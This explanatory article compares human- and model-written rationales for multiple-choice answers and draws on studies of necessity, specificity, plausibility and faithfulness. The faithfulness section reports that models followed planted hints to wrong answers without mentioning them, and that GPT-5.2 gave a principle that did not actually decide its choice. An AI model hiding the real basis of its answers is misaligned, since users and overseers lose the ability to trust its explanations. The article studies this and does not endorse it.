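# Do model-written rationales for multiple-choice answers match human-written ones? Necessity, specificity and how to measure them

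## What makes a rationale for a multiple-choice answer necessary and specific?

A rationale is a short free-text explanation of why an option in a multiple-choice question is correct or incorrect. Exam publishers print rationales with their sample questions to show candidates where they went wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write rationales too, and researchers use them to train and test other models. Comparing human-written and model-written rationales requires a standard that applies to both. Kawabata and Sugawara (2023) set such a standard in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, for which they hired crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to write several thousand rationales. Each rationale had to be necessary, meaning that the verdict on the option depends on it,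 and specific, meaning that it supports the verdict on that option and no other.

### The question and its options

The US National Board of Medical Examiners' item-writing guide, *Constructing Written Test Questions for the Health Sciences* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), divides a multiple-choice question into a stem and a set of options. The stem usually holds a passage or case description and ends in a lead-in, which is the question itself. One option is the keyed answer and the others are distractors. Researchers who test language models tend to call the keyed answer the gold answer. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) write C for the set of choices, a for the gold answer and C \ {a} for the distractors.

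Law school admission tests include short questions like this one. Accidents fell after a town installed speed cameras, and the mayor credits the cameras. Which fact most weakens the mayor's claim?

- (A) Traffic fell by a third that month.
- (B) The next town has cameras too.
- (C) Some drivers dislike cameras.
- (D) The cameras cost more than planned.

The gold answer is A. The word "most" matters because distractors need not be wholly wrong. Billings and colleagues give a medical case in which experts would call all five diagnoses at least somewhat likely and one the most likely. LSAC, the council that runs the US law school admission test, likewise warns candidates in the directions to its *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions* that several choices could conceivably answer a question and that they must pick the best.

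A selective rationale gives the reason for choosing an option, and an eliminative rationale gives the reason for rejecting one. LSAC publishes both kinds for its sample questions. One question presents the argument that current theory is wrong about supernovas of a certain size always producing neutron stars, because astronomers have found no neutron star where a supernova occurred in 1987. Test takers choose the fact that, if true, would most strengthen this argument. The correct option is that sensitive instruments have detected neutron stars much farther away, and LSAC's selective rationale is that this makes it less likely that the missing star is simply out of range. Another option is that this was the first supernova scientists observed in progress, and LSAC's eliminative rationale is that this has "no direct bearing" on whether the event left a neutron star behind.

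Kawabata and Sugawara asked for a separate rationale for every option because explaining a whole answer is hard. The reasoning can take several steps, and writers differ in which steps they spell out. Justifying the verdict on a single option is easier. They gave workers 1,200 questions from ReClor, a collection drawn from graduate admission exams, with the correct and incorrect options already marked, and the workers wrote one sentence per option. Each question has one correct option and three incorrect ones, so the finished dataset, RULE, has more test questions about why an option is wrong (2,218) than about why one is right (785).

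### The two criteria

Kawabata and Sugawara define a rationale as specific if it is well informed and supports only its own option. In the workers' instructions, they call this "particularity" and forbid generic facts that would suit the other options equally well. They required it because the four rationales for a question were to become the four answer options of a new question, and a rationale that fitted two of the original options would have spoiled the new question. Other workers therefore had to match each rationale to its option before it could go into the dataset.

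A necessary rationale is essential to the verdict on whether an option is correct. The instructions call this "essentiality" and give a test for it: "the option changes its correctness if the given rationale is not valid." Writers can apply the test on their own by supposing the rationale is false and asking whether the verdict still has support.

The instructions illustrate both failures with a passage on hypertension. Researchers suppose that westernized Black people have it more often because salty western food acts on a genetic adaptation to salt-poor surroundings, and the question asks which finding best supports this hypothesis. One wrong option is that the Yoruba, who have long lived far from any source of salt, do not have high blood pressure. "Yoruba people are not Westernized" is a bad rationale for rejecting this option because it would be wrong even if they were. According to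 the instructions, normal blood pressure in westernized Yoruba would contradict the researchers' account of the adaptation.

The correct option concerns descendants of Senegalese and Gambians, who usually have normal blood pressure and whose countries never lacked salt. The instructions reject the rationale "Senegal and Gambia are African nations that are relevant to the study" as too generic. That label is slightly odd, since the country names let any reader match the sentence to its option, but the sentence gives no reason. A specific rationale therefore has to do more than share words with its option. When a rationale gives its option away by repeating the option's words and adds no reason, researchers call this label leakage.

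When a question's lead-in includes "if true", the writer must accept the option as a fact and consider only what follows from it. The writer therefore can't reject D on the grounds that the cameras may not have gone over budget.

### What the passage leaves unsaid

Good rationales often contain something that is not in the question, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument explains why. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin distinguished between the ground (the fact a speaker appeals to), the claim (the conclusion) and the warrant (the assumption that links them). For example, the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda is a ground for the claim that he is a British citizen, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are British citizens.

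Speakers usually omit the warrant because it seems too obvious to state. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) recovered missing warrants by looking for an alternative warrant that leads from the same ground to the opposite claim. One commenter wanted to ban the declawing of cats on the ground that cats need their claws for defence. Someone who assumes that most house cats face no enemies could accept that ground and still think declawing should stay legal. The commenter must therefore have assumed that most house cats do face enemies.

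The speed-camera question contains two arguments, one inside the other. The mayor's claim is that the cameras caused accidents to fall, and the ground is that accidents fell after the cameras went up. The unstated warrant is that nothing else changed that could have had the same effect. Option A undermines that warrant, but the claim that it does so needs its own argument. The ground for this second claim is that traffic fell by a third, and the warrant is that fewer cars mean fewer accidents, with or without cameras. Neither the passage nor the option states this second warrant, so a writer who only copies from the question can restate the ground but not supply the warrant.

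Option A's effect on the mayor's claim depends on the warrant. Suppose instead that people drive faster on emptier roads and cause more accidents. The drop in traffic would then make the fall in accidents more impressive, and option A would strengthen the mayor's claim.

Habernal and colleagues report that argumentation theorists have disputed Toulmin's scheme because warrants and premises look distinct in his own examples but are hard to tell apart elsewhere. They also report that the warrant can be treated as another premise that supports the claim jointly with the first. The label matters little for judging a rationale, as long as the rationale includes the statement needed to support the verdict. A good rationale does not always need outside knowledge. In one RULE question, two people argue about the family, and one incorrect option is that they disagree about whether it is still traditional.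 According to the passage, both think it is not, which is enough to eliminate that option.

### Five rationales for the speed-camera question

The first four rationales below are for choosing A, and the last is for rejecting D.

| Verdict | Rationale | Necessary | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | With a third fewer cars on the road, accidents would have fallen even without the cameras. | Yes | Yes |
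| Choose A | What counts against the mayor's claim is another possible cause of the fall in accidents. | Yes | No |
| Choose A | A fall of a third in one month is an unusually large change in traffic. | No | Yes |
| Choose A | Road safety is a serious matter for any town. | No | No |
| Reject D | What the cameras cost has no bearing on whether they prevented accidents. | Yes | Yes |

The first rationale supplies the missing warrant. If it were false, that is, if accidents would have stayed at their old level despite the lighter traffic, A would explain nothing and be no stronger than B. The rationale is also about traffic, which no other option mentions.

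The sentence about another possible cause also passes the denial test, since A would be pointless if rival causes did not count. But it supports rejecting B, C and D just as well, because none of them offers a rival cause. A careful reader could still trace it to A, but would have to work out which option meets the standard, because the sentence doesn't explain that.

The sentence about the size of the change is specific but not necessary. It gives A some support and has nothing to do with cost, drivers' feelings or the next town. But even if traffic often changes by a third, it still fell that month and fewer cars still mean fewer accidents, so the verdict doesn't change. Sentences like this are easy to mistake for good rationales because they are on topic and probably true. The remark about road safety is neither specific nor necessary, since it fits every option equally well and the verdict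 doesn't depend on it.

The rationale against D mentions only cost. "This is irrelevant to the mayor's claim" would be true of D, but also of B and C. Human writers and models both write such blanket dismissals. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) includes crowdsourced and generated examples, one of which rejects all of a question's wrong options in a single sentence by saying that nobody takes a test in any of those places.

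Option D also shows that the denial test in the workers' instructions is worded too strongly. If cost did bear on whether the cameras worked, that would remove the stated reason for rejecting D, but it would not make D the right answer. The workable version of the test is whether denying the rationale leaves the verdict unsupported.

Even that version of the test is hard to apply when an option is wrong for two separate reasons. In another RULE question, the argument is that the EZ Corporation could raise its profits by holding more staff parties during business hours, because companies that hold frequent social events have higher profits on average. One incorrect answer to "which most weakens the argument" is that such events leave employees less time for their duties. The worker who rejected it wrote that social events can re-energize employees, as a lunch break does. That is sensible,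 but the higher average profits already reflect any working time the events take up, so the option fails even if parties re-energize nobody. Read strictly, the denial test would reject both the worker's rationale and the argument from average profits, because if either is denied, the other still shows that the option is wrong. A rater has to decide beforehand whether "unsupported" means without any support at all or without the support that this line of reasoning gave.

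### Accuracy, persuasiveness and faithfulness

A rationale can be necessary and specific even if it is false. Sun and colleagues found that generated rationales were often factually wrong, with "carpets are made of wood" as one example. Suppose a test-taker picks B and explains that the cameras in the next town brought no fall in accidents there. The explanation concerns only B, and the case for B depends on it, but the test-taker made it up. When a correct verdict has only one line of support, a necessary rationale has to be true, so false but necessary rationales occur mainly with wrong answers. Raters may rarely see them if they grade only rationales for correct verdicts, but they need a separate score for accuracy if they also grade a model's mistakes.

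Persuasiveness is separate from necessity and specificity. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls how convincing an explanation is to people its "plausibility". A fluent paragraph about how large the drop in traffic was may convince a hurried reader that A is right without explaining why traffic matters. The plain sentence about cost may be all that D requires, even if it looks thin.

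Jacovi and Goldberg contrast plausibility with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Camburu, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the correct argument for a task, since the correct argument exists independently of any model. Balepur and colleagues want models to justify their multiple-choice answers and graders to score the justifications for factuality, plausibility and faithfulness. They use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that the explanation supports the answer, which is closer to necessity.

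A rationale can meet both of Kawabata and Sugawara's criteria and still be unfaithful in the stricter sense. Suppose a model picks A because its instructions contain the words "the answer is A", but writes that accidents would have fallen anyway with a third fewer cars on the road. The rationale still meets both criteria, but it isn't the reason the model picked A. A faithful rationale would have mentioned the hint, but it would have been useless as a reason for A.

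Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) created this situation with 100 medical exam questions in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. Without hints, all three models they tested answered at least 86% of the questions correctly. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of the wrong-hint cases.

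Planted hints are a hard test, and explanations do better on ordinary inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer, itself a language model, to predict the model's decision on a slightly altered case. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

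An observer who goes from 70% to 79% correct scores 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about how the models decide. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would take no active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, which shows that the stated principle did not decide the first choice, even though it was a reasonable justification for it.

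A rater can judge necessity and specificity from the question, the options and the rationale alone. Judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model that wrote the rationale, and even these give indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions. The human rationales in RULE don't record a decision process either, because their writers were shown the correct answers and argued for verdicts they had not reached themselves. Kawabata and Sugawara compared 50 pairs of human and model rationales and chose the better one in each pair based on necessity and specificity.

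## What have head-to-head comparisons of human and model rationales found?

In Kawabata and Sugawara's comparison of 50 pairs of rationales, the human rationale was better in 35 and the model's in 15. The model was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT released in late 2022. Human rationales have not always won in other studies. In one, crowdworkers preferred text-davinci-003's rationales about two-thirds of the time. The studies differ in who wrote the human rationales, what the raters had to decide and whether the model knew the correct answer, which explains much of the conflict between their results.

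### Fifty pairs judged on necessity and specificity

Kawabata and Sugawara recruited their human writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, from workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. Candidates first answered ten ReClor questions. Those who got at least eight right then wrote a rationale for each option of another question, using detailed instructions and eight worked examples. The researchers judged these rationales by necessity and specificity. Fifty-seven people passed, and about 50 of them wrote rationales for the dataset, at two dollars per question.

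These writers were good at the exam, knew the two criteria and could see which option was correct. InstructGPT was given less guidance. Its prompt resembled one that Kawabata and Sugawara had used for chain-of-thought answering, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it names an answer. The chain-of-thought prompt contained a few solved questions, each with a crowdworker's rationale for the correct option. InstructGPT was therefore probably imitating the human writers it was being compared with, perhaps without any example of a rationale against an option. Kawabata and Sugawara do not say whether they told it which options were correct.

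The researchers shuffled the order of the rationales and picked the better one in each pair themselves. They had written the workers' instructions and read the workers' test pieces, so they may have recognised the human-written rationales by their style despite the shuffling.

Each verdict covered both necessity and specificity, so a judge comparing a rationale that is only necessary with one that is only specific would have to decide which fault is worse. The score of 35 to 15 isn't enough to tell how often the researchers faced this choice or how they made it.

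The main text of the paper contains no agreement figure for the 50 pairs and no split between correct and incorrect options. The split could matter because InstructGPT did much better on correct options in another test. Given an option and four human rationales, it picked the matching rationale for 90% of the correct options but only 32% of the incorrect ones. If the gap was as large for the rationales it wrote, its score would depend heavily on how many of the 50 options were incorrect, which would be about three-quarters in a random draw. The sample is also small, so the humans' true win rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

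When the researchers re-examined the 15 pairs that the humans had lost, they found that five of the human rationales did not adequately support the verdict on the option. In the other ten, the human rationale was presumably adequate but the model's was better. They don't report how many of the model's 35 losing rationales were inadequate, but they do report that InstructGPT came close to the humans when the passage stated the reason explicitly and struggled when the reason was implicit.

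From the five failures, Kawabata and Sugawara infer that roughly 10% of the rationales in their dataset may be unreasonable. This inference holds only if the 50 human rationales came from the finished dataset. In that case, other workers had already screened them by matching rationales to options, a step that removed 972 of the original 4,800. Nobody had screened the model's rationales this way, so the comparison may have favored the human ones, particularly on specificity.

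### Crowdworkers' preferences on everyday questions

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than text-davinci-003, on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about daily life. Two sets of crowdsourced rationales exist for these questions. The older set, CoS-E, is full of broken sentences. For a question about the result of applying for a job, where the gold answer is "being employed", the entire rationale is "being employed applying for job". Researchers made the second set, ECQA, to fix such problems, and asked its writers to explain why the gold answer is right and why the other options are wrong.

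Wiegreffe and colleagues used a summer 2021 version of GPT-3 that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each of 250 questions, they gave it the gold answer and 8 to 24 example questions with rationales. Three crowdworkers then compared each GPT-3 rationale with the human one and chose the one that better explained the answer. They could also call the two equally good or equally bad, or pick one and note that it was close.

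In the first round, the examples in the prompt came from the same human-written dataset that GPT-3 was compared with. For the second round, the researchers wrote 115 careful rationales and drew the examples from those.

| Human rationales | Examples shown to GPT-3 | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | From CoS-E | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
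| CoS-E | By the researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | From ECQA | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | By the researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |

The raters agreed moderately about CoS-E and less about ECQA, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

GPT-3 imitated the examples it was given, even reproducing a misspelt phrase from CoS-E about rivers that flow "trough" valleys. This may explain the high tie rate in the first row, since raters have little reason to choose between two bad rationales. Better examples helped a lot. Raters comparing GPT-3's old and new rationales for the ECQA round preferred the new ones 74.7% of the time and the old ones 15.9%. The gain against the ECQA writers was smaller, but it turned a clear loss into a draw.

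On the job question, two of the three raters preferred GPT-3's rationale to the ECQA one, which gives some idea of what they rewarded. GPT-3 wrote that applying for a job can result in being employed, "which is a positive outcome". This only repeats the question and the answer, then adds a remark that the answer does not depend on. The ECQA writer explained that an application leads to an interview, which leads to being employed, then dismissed the other options together by saying that applying may not result in them. Unlike GPT-3's rationale, this one includes a step between the application and the job.

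Ratings of separate qualities suggest that this example is not an outlier. Wiegreffe and colleagues had crowdworkers score the rationales one at a time, on scales from −1 to 1. ECQA's rationales scored 0.6 for providing new information, compared with 0.1 for GPT-3's. They also scored higher on whether the information supported the answer (0.7 to 0.5). But the raters found GPT-3's rationales more acceptable overall (0.5 to 0.1). ECQA's rationales had much worse grammar, and the raters tended to think they contained too much information. Across all the rationales in the study, acceptability correlated with grammar at 0.31 and with new information at just 0.05.

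None of these scores covers specificity. The researchers hid the four wrong options from the raters because, in trials, disagreeing with the gold answer had made it hard to judge a rationale fairly. They acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged ECQA, whose writers had spent part of each rationale on options the raters couldn't see. Hiding the options also meant that the raters couldn't check whether a rationale fitted another option equally well.

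Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, also used CommonsenseQA and ECQA, with all the answer options shown. They gave their model, text-davinci-003, more support by adding two things to each prompt: facts retrieved for that question from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and five examples they had written. The examples explained why the chosen option was right and why the others were not, so the model's rationales had the same scope as ECQA's.

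Three crowdworkers judged each of 250 pairs, and according to the paper they preferred the model's rationale 67.2% of the time and the human one 37.8%. These shares add up to 105%, so at least one is wrong. The second should probably be 32.8%, which would bring the total to 100% and is exactly 82 of 250 questions or 246 of 750 votes. No whole number of questions or votes gives 37.8%. Whichever figure is wrong, the crowdworkers preferred the model's rationale in a clear majority of cases.

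Raters agreed only weakly (alpha was 0.13), which can happen even when a solid majority of votes favours the model. If every rater preferred the model's kind of text two times out of three, whatever the question, the model would get about 67% of the votes and alpha would be close to 0. The result of Mishra and colleagues looks much like this. It is evidence that crowdworkers liked the model's style, but much weaker evidence about which particular rationales were good.

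The raters also scored each rationale on seven-point scales. They rated the model's rationales higher than ECQA's for new information, convincing refutation of the other options and sufficiency to justify the answer. They found the model's rationales more repetitive and saw little difference in factual accuracy or support for the answer. Sufficiency and convincing refutation are this study's closest measures of necessity and specificity, but the raters agreed even less about these two qualities than about their overall preference. For sufficiency, alpha was 0.08 on the model's rationales and 0.07 on ECQA's. For refutation, it was 0.09 and 0.03.

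In one published example, the question is what a bean bag chair should sit on. The gold answer is "floor", and the distractors are "house", "den", "family room" and "wood". The model's rationale is that, by common sense, such chairs go on floors, and that the floor is the most usual place even though a chair can also be in a house or a den. The ECQA writer says that people generally put bean bag chairs on a floor and should not put them on anything else in the list. Both state the answer as a fact without explaining it. Neither points out that "den" is wrong because the question is about what the chair rests on, and a den is the room around it. A rater comparing the two rationales would therefore have had little basis for choosing between them on necessity.

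### Physicians' rationales for medical questions

*Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) takes its human rationales from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students. These detailed rationales go through a review process involving more than 50 physicians, all of whom did well in the USMLE. The researchers took 150 AMBOSS questions with images, spread evenly over five difficulty levels. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, answered each question and explained its choice.

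A doctor with 35 years of experience, a nurse and a third-year medical student compared GPT-4V's rationales with those from AMBOSS. The raters did not know which rationales came from GPT-4V or whether it had answered correctly.

| GPT-4V's answer | Expert preferred | Tie | GPT-4V preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (95 questions) | 19 | 61 | 15 |
| Wrong (55 questions) | 47 | 8 | 0 |

When GPT-4V answered correctly, its rationales were about as good as the physicians'. Raters saw no difference in most of the pairs, and the 19-to-15 split among the rest could easily have arisen by chance. Raters never preferred GPT-4V's rationale when its answer was wrong.

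Blinding could do little when GPT-4V was wrong. The AMBOSS rationale always argued for the gold answer, so the two texts argued for different answers, and a rater who knew the medicine could work out which was right and was largely marking the answer. The raters also found faults in GPT-4V's reasoning, with the model misreading the image in 42 of the 55 wrong cases and drawing a faulty inference in 25. They judged the reasoning comprehensive in 79% of the correct cases and 7% of the wrong ones. The eight ties are a little worrying, because in those cases the raters ranked an argument for a wrong answer equal to an expert's argument for the right one.

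How a researcher handles wrong answers can change the main result. The experts led 66 to 15 across all 150 questions, but the result was close to a draw on the 95 that were answered correctly.

### Why the results conflict

The clearest evidence is that the result depends on which human rationales the model is compared with. In their second round, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the same GPT-3 rationales, for the same questions, with human rationales from both CoS-E and ECQA. GPT-3's share of the preferences was 78.9% against CoS-E but 45.7% against ECQA. A finding that a model beats humans may therefore reflect little more than careless human rationales. The two groups of humans who did best against models, the qualified workers that Kawabata and Sugawara trained and the physicians behind AMBOSS, had both been through some form of quality control.

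The raters also used different criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara judged rationales by necessity and specificity, while the crowdworkers on CommonsenseQA chose the rationale that they preferred or that better explained the answer. The crowdworkers' overall verdicts depended more on grammar than on information. A fluent rationale that adds nothing can therefore win under their instructions, though it should lose under Kawabata and Sugawara's stricter criteria. None of these studies scored necessity and specificity separately, so even the 35-to-15 result doesn't show whether the model was weaker on one criterion or both.

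Ties complicate the comparison further. All 50 pairs in the logic study had a winner, but the medical raters declared a tie in 61 of the 95 cases where GPT-4V was right. If they had been forced to choose in those cases, they might have mostly favored either the experts or the model.

The age of the models can't explain the sharpest remaining disagreement, because it involves a single model. Text-davinci-003 won 30% of its pairs in the logic study and 67.2% in the study by Mishra and colleagues. The studies used different writers and raters, and they also differed in at least two other ways, the model's prompt and the kind of question. On CommonsenseQA, the prompt contained retrieved facts and the researchers' own examples, and similar examples had already raised GPT-3's share against ECQA by 11 percentage points. ReClor questions often depend on an assumption that the passage leaves unstated,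 so a writer can contribute something by finding it. Many CommonsenseQA questions depend on a fact that everybody knows, such as where people put bean bag chairs, which leaves less for a human writer to add or a model to miss. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap each one explains.

Another large difference between the studies is whether the model knew the gold answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues supplied it for every question. Mishra and colleagues supplied the answer from a separate question-answering system, and for this comparison kept only the questions that system had answered correctly. GPT-4V had to find the answer itself, and the quality of its rationales fell sharply when it answered incorrectly.

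Giving a model the correct answer helps it write a rationale, though perhaps less than it appears to. GPT-3 could answer only 51% of the CommonsenseQA questions on its own. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave it the gold answers and compared its rationales for the questions it could answer on its own with those for the questions it couldn't. Raters found both groups equally acceptable, at 0.5, but scored support for the answer at 0.7 for the questions it could answer and 0.3 for the others. The gold answer allowed GPT-3 to write rationales that read well, but it still argued less well for answers it couldn't have found itself.

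A later study of medical questions found a hint of the same effect. Ch'en, Day and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions*, had GPT-4 answer 80 questions in August 2023 and write a rationale for every option. It answered 75 correctly. For the other five, the researchers told it the right answer and had it write new rationales. Eight course directors at a medical school then rated the rationales for their own questions. They considered 66% of the sets usable without changes, but gave lower ratings to the sets for the five questions GPT-4 had first got wrong. Five is a very small sample, and the researchers note that those questions may have been flawed, with more than one defensible answer. The study also had no human-written rationales for comparison, and several of the directors had never written any for their courses, mostly for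 lack of time.

Readers find it hard to separate a rationale from its answer. In a second experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 22 employees of an industrial research laboratory answered 15 questions, then saw a system's answer to each one with a model-written rationale. On a scale from 1 for misleading to 7 for helpful, their ratings centred on 6 or 7 when they agreed with the system's answer and on 2 or 3 when they disagreed. A comparison that mixes right and wrong answers will therefore measure accuracy as well as the quality of the rationales. Using only correct answers avoids this problem but leaves out the questions on which the model's rationales are likely to be worst.

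The way rationales are selected also affects the result. The researchers usually took only the model's most probable rationale for each question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA, all three raters accepted 46.3% of the rationales. They then generated four more for each question, and for 79.5% of the questions all three raters accepted at least one of the five. A second model, trained on such ratings, could pick out many of the good ones. On 156 questions, its choices scored 0.7 for new information, against 0.1 for GPT-3's most probable rationales. Even an old model could therefore produce more informative rationales than its default output suggested. Selection may also have affected the logic study, where the human rationales had probably been filtered and the model's had not.

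### Newer models

Model age matters when other things stay the same, as a series of studies with school mathematics problems illustrates. Raters in these studies scored each explanation from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two, and the problems were not multiple-choice. In the first study in *Can Large Language Models Generate Middle School Mathematics Explanations*, the researchers had text-davinci-003 turn tutoring chat records into explanations. They threw out 31 of the 57 results for bad structure or wrong mathematics. Teachers who didn't know the source gave the remaining 26 an average of about 2.6, compared with 4.2 for explanations by other teachers.

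The researchers repeated the exercise in June 2023 with GPT-4, which made mathematical errors in only 2 of 33 explanations. New raters scored the old and new explanations together, and rated GPT-4 far above its predecessor and about level with the teachers. That comparison included only ten teacher explanations, and they dealt with different problems. The researchers therefore ran a larger test on 100 randomly chosen problems, each with one explanation by a teacher and one by GPT-4. Ten raters, who again did not know the source of each explanation, gave GPT-4 an average of 4.3 and the teachers 3.7.

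GPT-4 had the correct answers in its prompt for this last test, which removed one of the main ways it could fail. Several raters also said that they had taken length as a sign of quality and had not checked every explanation for errors. Four of the 100 GPT-4 explanations contained faulty wording or used a different method from the one the problem called for, though all four reached the right answer. The rise from 2.6 to above 4 is too large for these effects to explain fully. But raters preferred GPT-4's explanations to the teachers' partly because they liked explicit, step-by-step prose, and an explanation can be written that way without giving a reason that the answer depends on.

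If the change from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 made that much difference in mathematics, the 35-to-15 result is a poor guide to models of 2026. The multiple-choice comparisons are all about as old. The newest model in any of them is GPT-4V, from 2023, and it was compared with physicians only on preference. These comparisons do not settle whether a current model would write more necessary or more specific rationales than qualified humans.

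In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can describe experts' reasoning better than the experts can. They studied how mathematics tutors respond to pupils' mistakes. Their human benchmark was a three-step guide that other researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, 320 conversations that included experts' actual responses, and asked it to write down the steps that such experts follow.

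The researchers tested the guides by their effects rather than by asking anyone which was the better explanation. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics read one of the guides and then replied to pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were. Novices with the model's guide came about half a point closer to the experts' scores than novices with the human guide. This advantage appeared only when the researchers had shown the model the experts at work. When the model wrote a guide from general knowledge alone, novices did no better with it than with the human one.

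These findings give some reason to doubt that expert-written rationales set the upper limit on quality. People who make good decisions may leave out part of what guides them, and a model with enough examples of those decisions may be able to recover it. The link to multiple-choice rationales is loose, however, because a tutor's guide describes a general procedure, while a rationale has to justify one verdict on one option. The model's advantage in this experiment also came mainly from warmth. The model's guide included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the human guide listed encouragement as one of many possibilities. Cho and colleagues found that the two groups of novices differed clearly in how caring their replies were, but not significantly in how useful they were.

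## What justification do model rationales leave out?

Kawabata and Sugawara, who judged the 50 pairs themselves, had the impression that InstructGPT did poorly when the passage didn't state the reason for a verdict, but they give no counts. This suggests that in such cases its rationales repeat the facts and omit the assumption that makes them relevant.

The speed-camera question shows the difference. Suppose the passage had included the sentence "Accidents in the town rise and fall with traffic." Anyone could then justify choosing A, the fall in traffic, by copying that sentence. The actual passage has no such sentence, and a writer who draws only on the page might produce this:

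- Traffic fell by a third that month, which weakens the mayor's claim that the cameras reduced accidents.

This is true and reads like an explanation, but it only joins the option to the verdict with the word "which". It leaves out the reason, that fewer cars mean fewer accidents. A rationale against B can fail in the same way. "The cameras in the next town do not weaken the mayor's claim" repeats the verdict and leaves out the reason, which is that we can't tell from B whether accidents fell there too.

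Kawabata and Sugawara asked the human writers for the rationale that the question writer had implicitly assumed, and told them to add reasoning and background knowledge that the passage does not state. InstructGPT's prompt, modelled on one that contained example rationales, may not have conveyed this requirement as clearly. The prompt may therefore explain some of the model's omissions.

People also sometimes leave out the reason, even with instructions. The researchers checked 50 rationales for correct options and 50 for incorrect ones, and found that three of the first group and one of the second meant much the same as the option itself. For an option describing an actress as highly paid and extremely popular, one worker wrote that the passage shows she is affluent and renowned.

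### Four types of reasoning

Kawabata and Sugawara sorted the human rationales in two ways. A direct rationale explicitly explains why the option is right or wrong, while an indirect one only provides relevant facts. A contextual rationale relies on the content of the passage, including interpretations and summaries of it, while an external one relies on common sense or norms that are not in the passage.

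One direct and external rationale concerns the principle that a just government restricts its citizens only when they directly threaten other people's health or property. One incorrect option is that such a government could censor magazines and films that criticize it. The worker rejected this option because magazines and films don't threaten anyone's health or property. That reason is enough to rule out the option, but it relies on knowledge about magazines and films that isn't in the passage.

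One worker wrote an indirect and contextual rationale for a question about a doctor's main point. The doctor argues that a therapy is expensive and complicated, so being better than no therapy is not enough to justify it. The correct option is that the therapy's possible effectiveness does not sufficiently justify using it. The worker wrote that the therapy's other costs must be considered because it is neither cheap nor simple. These facts are in the passage, but the reader still has to work out why they make this option the main point.

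The researchers classified 100 random subquestions from the dataset and another 100 that InstructGPT had answered incorrectly. A subquestion asks why one option is right or wrong and offers human-written rationales as answer choices.

| Type of rationale | Random sample | InstructGPT's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and contextual | 37 | 47 |
| Direct and external | 22 | 20 |
| Indirect (contextual or external) | 41 | 33 |

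By this count, about two-fifths of the human rationales leave the reader to infer the last step to the verdict, so even carefully selected rationales can be incomplete.

The second column describes the rationales that InstructGPT failed to recognize, not those it failed to write. It also doesn't quite match the researchers' impression of the model's writing. The errors contain more direct and contextual rationales than the random sample does, and for these the passage supplies the facts and the rationale spells out the reason. If unstated reasons were the main obstacle, the errors should contain more external rationales instead.

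The difference between 37 and 47 could easily be chance in samples of this size. The samples also differ in their mix of subquestions. Going by InstructGPT's published accuracies, about nine in ten of its errors were on subquestions about incorrect options, which make up only three-quarters of the dataset. If rationales for rejecting an option tend to be direct and contextual, as in "the two speakers agree about this", that alone could explain the difference.

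### Why wrong options are wrong

Kawabata and Sugawara made each subquestion by giving InstructGPT a main question and one of its options and having it write a question about why that option was right or wrong. For example, one main question asks what mistake an argument makes, and one of its incorrect options is that the argument confuses probability and certainty. The subquestion for that option asks what evidence there is that the argument does not make this mistake. The answer choices are the four original rationales, and the correct one is the rationale written for that option.

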